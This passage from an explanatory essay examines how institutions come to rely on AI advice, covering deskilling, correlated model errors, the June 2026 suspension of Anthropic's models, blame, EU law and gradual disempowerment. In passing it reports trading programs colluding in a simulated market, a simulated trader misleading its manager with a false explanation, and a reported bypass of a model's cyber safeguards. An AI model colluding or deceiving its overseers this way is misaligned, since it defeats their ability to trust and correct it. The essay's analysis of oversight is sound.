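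Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can change the final decision, though. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who did this were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Recording judgements first also doubles part of the work, so an agency might do it for a random sample of cases. For decisions such as lockdowns, where nobody can establish afterwards which choice was right, the test can show how often officials changed their minds but not whether they should have.

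### Skills that fade

People who rely on a system for long enough may lose the ability to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this at four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI that helped them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

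The true drop could be from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and lost skill may not explain all of it. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies in total, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before AI was introduced. That suggests the patients or the workload had changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The result is a good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but one study of 19 doctors can't establish how large it is.

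### From hospitals to ministries and security teams

Medical results probably apply best to security teams. Like nurses, security analysts judge a stream of alarms, most of them false, with help from software that ranks them. They also learn from routine cases, so if machines handled the routine threats, as Geer proposes, trainees would no longer see thousands of them before facing an unusual attack. Security teams have the advantage of being able to test themselves realistically, by hiring people to attack the network and seeing who notices.

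The experiment with nurses is a much worse match for ministries. Each nurse judged patients alone, while a lockdown proposal passes through scientists, officials and ministers over several days, and someone will probably object if it is bad. But if they all start from one model's forecast, their agreement is weaker evidence that the proposal is good than it looks. They might also spend a week arguing over three options without asking why the system produced those three.

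In a ministry, loss of skill is mainly a danger among staff, since few ministers could build a forecast to begin with. A junior economist who has never made an inflation forecast without AI may not notice when one looks wrong. The ministry may not discover this for years, because it needs that judgement most in a crisis and crises are rare, whereas an endoscopy centre can check its doctors' skill every month by counting the adenomas they find.

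### Similar systems, similar mistakes

When one institution defers to AI, the harm is limited if others still make their own judgements. Suppose 20 banks each use a model that is wrong about a certain kind of shock 5% of the time. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least ten banks are wrong at once is about one in 100 million. If all the banks use the same model, the chance that all 20 are wrong is 5%. The CrowdStrike outage was a shared failure like this, because the affected organisations all used the same software.

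Buying AI models from different suppliers may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

In finance, The Brussels Times reports that the ESRB's scientific advisers, much like Breeden, have warned about firms' systems all reacting alike. Lagarde also cited research in which trading programs learned to collude in a simulated market without communicating. A supervisor who watched only one of those programs could easily have missed the collusion.

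Disagreement between institutions therefore has some value, even though inconsistency is also a kind of failure. When the four governments of the UK chose different Covid restrictions, at least some of them probably chose badly, but each could see how the others' choices turned out. If all four had followed the same adviser, they would not have been able to make that comparison.

### The models that disappeared in June

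An institution can also suddenly lose access to the AI that advises it. The American export-control order that cut Europe off in June 2026 required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't reliably separate its customers by nationality. Anthropic's older models remained available.

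The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks, but thought the weakness was too narrow to justify a recall. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known case of the United States using export controls against a specific frontier AI model.

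Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that both models became available again in Europe after Anthropic agreed to coordinate its safety rules and releases with the American government. This conflicts with Lagarde's account that the model with weaker cyber safeguards stayed restricted.

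Lagarde also said that the cut-off had caused no visible disruption to the financial system, according to Bentzien (2026), in *EZB/Lagarde*. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only about a week, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), so banks had hardly had time to depend on it. Lagarde was worried about a future in which almost every institution uses a few models to adjust its trading or find weaknesses in its own systems. According to IO+, European research laboratories, which had put the models to use quickly, had more trouble.

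A bank can prepare for losing access to its model by keeping a second one ready. An older model from the same supplier would have been enough in June, but it would be useless if a future order covered all of that supplier's models. A model that the bank runs on its own computers is harder for anyone else to switch off, though it may be less capable. Some companies may also depend on a new model without having chosen it, because their software automatically adopts the supplier's latest version. The safest fallback is staff who can still do the work, but long reliance on the model tends to erode their skills.

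### Who takes the blame

An official is usually safer following the machine than overruling it, but she may still take the blame if it fails badly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame for its failure, even with little control over what happened, and so protects the system and the company behind it.

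A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly fits this pattern. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had clearly neglected her job, but people are bad at watching a machine for hours when they hardly ever have to intervene.

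For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts considered users of AI and the public most vulnerable to its risks, but thought developers, governments and regulators most responsible for dealing with them. An official who has 90 seconds for each evacuation order is in a user's position, even though she signs the order.

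### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under the Act, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

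The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters and ambulances, so it would probably cover a tool like Copenhagen's. The list also includes safety components in electricity and water supply, though the Act's introduction excludes components that serve only cyber security. Decisions on interest rates, lockdowns and evacuation orders aren't on the list. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, if they pose no significant risk. This could be a weakness, because whoever prepares a decision can have real authority over it.

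These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply to the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2028.

The Ohio State researchers complain that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's judgement. This is slightly unfair, since the article mentions automation bias, but they have a point. The nurses didn't know when the AI was misleading them, and a warning that this can happen wouldn't have helped them identify which of the ten estimates to distrust. The Act would be stronger if it required evidence that overseers catch errors.

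An older rule covers decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision, but the EU's highest court made that harder in 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, gave her a poor score. The court ruled that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

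The court thus looked at real authority as well as formal authority. But Article 22 protects individuals only from decisions about them. It could help someone like the Dutch parents whose benefits claims a model had selected for checking, though it offers little protection against a bad decision on interest rates.

### When oversight makes things worse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they fail to spot an algorithm's errors and often make its good recommendations worse. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and that person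 takes the blame when something goes wrong.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports him, because the officials' uninformed reviews made the process look more careful than it was.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the evidence and reject the plan. An understaffed county emergency office could hardly meet this standard alone, and the standard might also keep out systems that would do better than the people they replace. The failures Green describes aren't universal, though. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania resisted faulty scores, and Petrov was right to distrust his computers. Green's proposal leaves room for this kind of oversight if agencies first show that their own staff would do as well, whereas rejecting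 human oversight altogether would rule it out.

### Limits borrowed from administrative law

A government agency may understand chemicals or aircraft far better than the politicians who created it and the judges who review its decisions, and it may drift from its purpose. Legislatures have long had to oversee such agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) suggests adapting the rules that American law uses to control agencies for cases where AI regulates AI. The rules could also apply to a flood authority that uses AI.

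Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. By that standard, "keep residents safe" would be too vague an instruction for an evacuation system. An order to clear a district when the expected deaths from staying exceed those from leaving is much clearer, though someone would still have to approve the assumptions. Caputo would reserve some decisions, such as those about autonomous weapons, for people or for AI under close human instruction. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that define their powers. By analogy, an AI shouldn't decide how far its own authority extends.

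Other rules concern procedure. A judge who can't assess an agency's science can still check that the agency considered the evidence and that its stated reasons are the ones it acted on, not excuses invented later. Agencies must also publish proposed rules and respond to public comments. That process is far too slow to use during a fire, but it would suit a county deciding, the winter before, which conditions should trigger automatic evacuation orders.

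The requirement to give true reasons will be the hardest to apply to AI. A language model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, as the simulated trader did when it misled its manager. Caputo thinks that methods for inspecting a model's reasoning and internal workings could eventually give people more insight into its decisions than they had into an official's. If those methods don't become reliable, a court that reviewed a model's stated reasons might not be reviewing the real ones. He calls his proposals preliminary.

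### Many reasonable handovers

These limits apply to one system or one decision at a time. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many handovers could together erode human control even if each was reasonable. They note that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over this work, the state has less reason to listen to the people who used to do it.

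The effects can then spread from one area to another. Companies that earn more from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and a government that relies on AI to draft those laws has fewer officials who might object. This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake or any AI seeking power. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, since some of them raise little tax from their citizens and give those citizens little say in government.

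People could overlook the total loss if they judge each handover separately. Suppose a ministry makes ten handovers, and each reduces its remaining ability to work without AI by 10%. Each loss may be well worth it for a faster service, but after all ten, the ministry has about 35% of the ability it started with.

Institutions can, however, grant authority narrowly and take it back. The Maeslant computer controls one pair of gates and has gained no other powers since 1997. Stanford dropped its vaccine formula within days, and Germany's emergency brake expired on a date set in the law. These examples count against any claim that delegation can only grow.

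But Stanford could drop its formula because department heads still knew who was treating Covid patients. Argentina also took back the authority it had delegated when it abandoned its fixed exchange rate, but only after great economic damage. People have never taken back share trading, and hardly anyone could now do it at the speed the market requires. Whether an institution can withdraw authority depends on whether it still has another way to make the decision, and it can test this. For example, a central bank could prepare one forecast a year without AI and compare it with the usual one. Laws could also give each delegation an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for renewing it.

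The argument that people can take decisions back from AI is weakest when they defer to it without formally giving it authority. Parliament can repeal a law that lets a machine close schools. But if ministers have merely stopped disagreeing with their AI adviser, there is no law to repeal, and Parliament would first have to find out that they had stopped.
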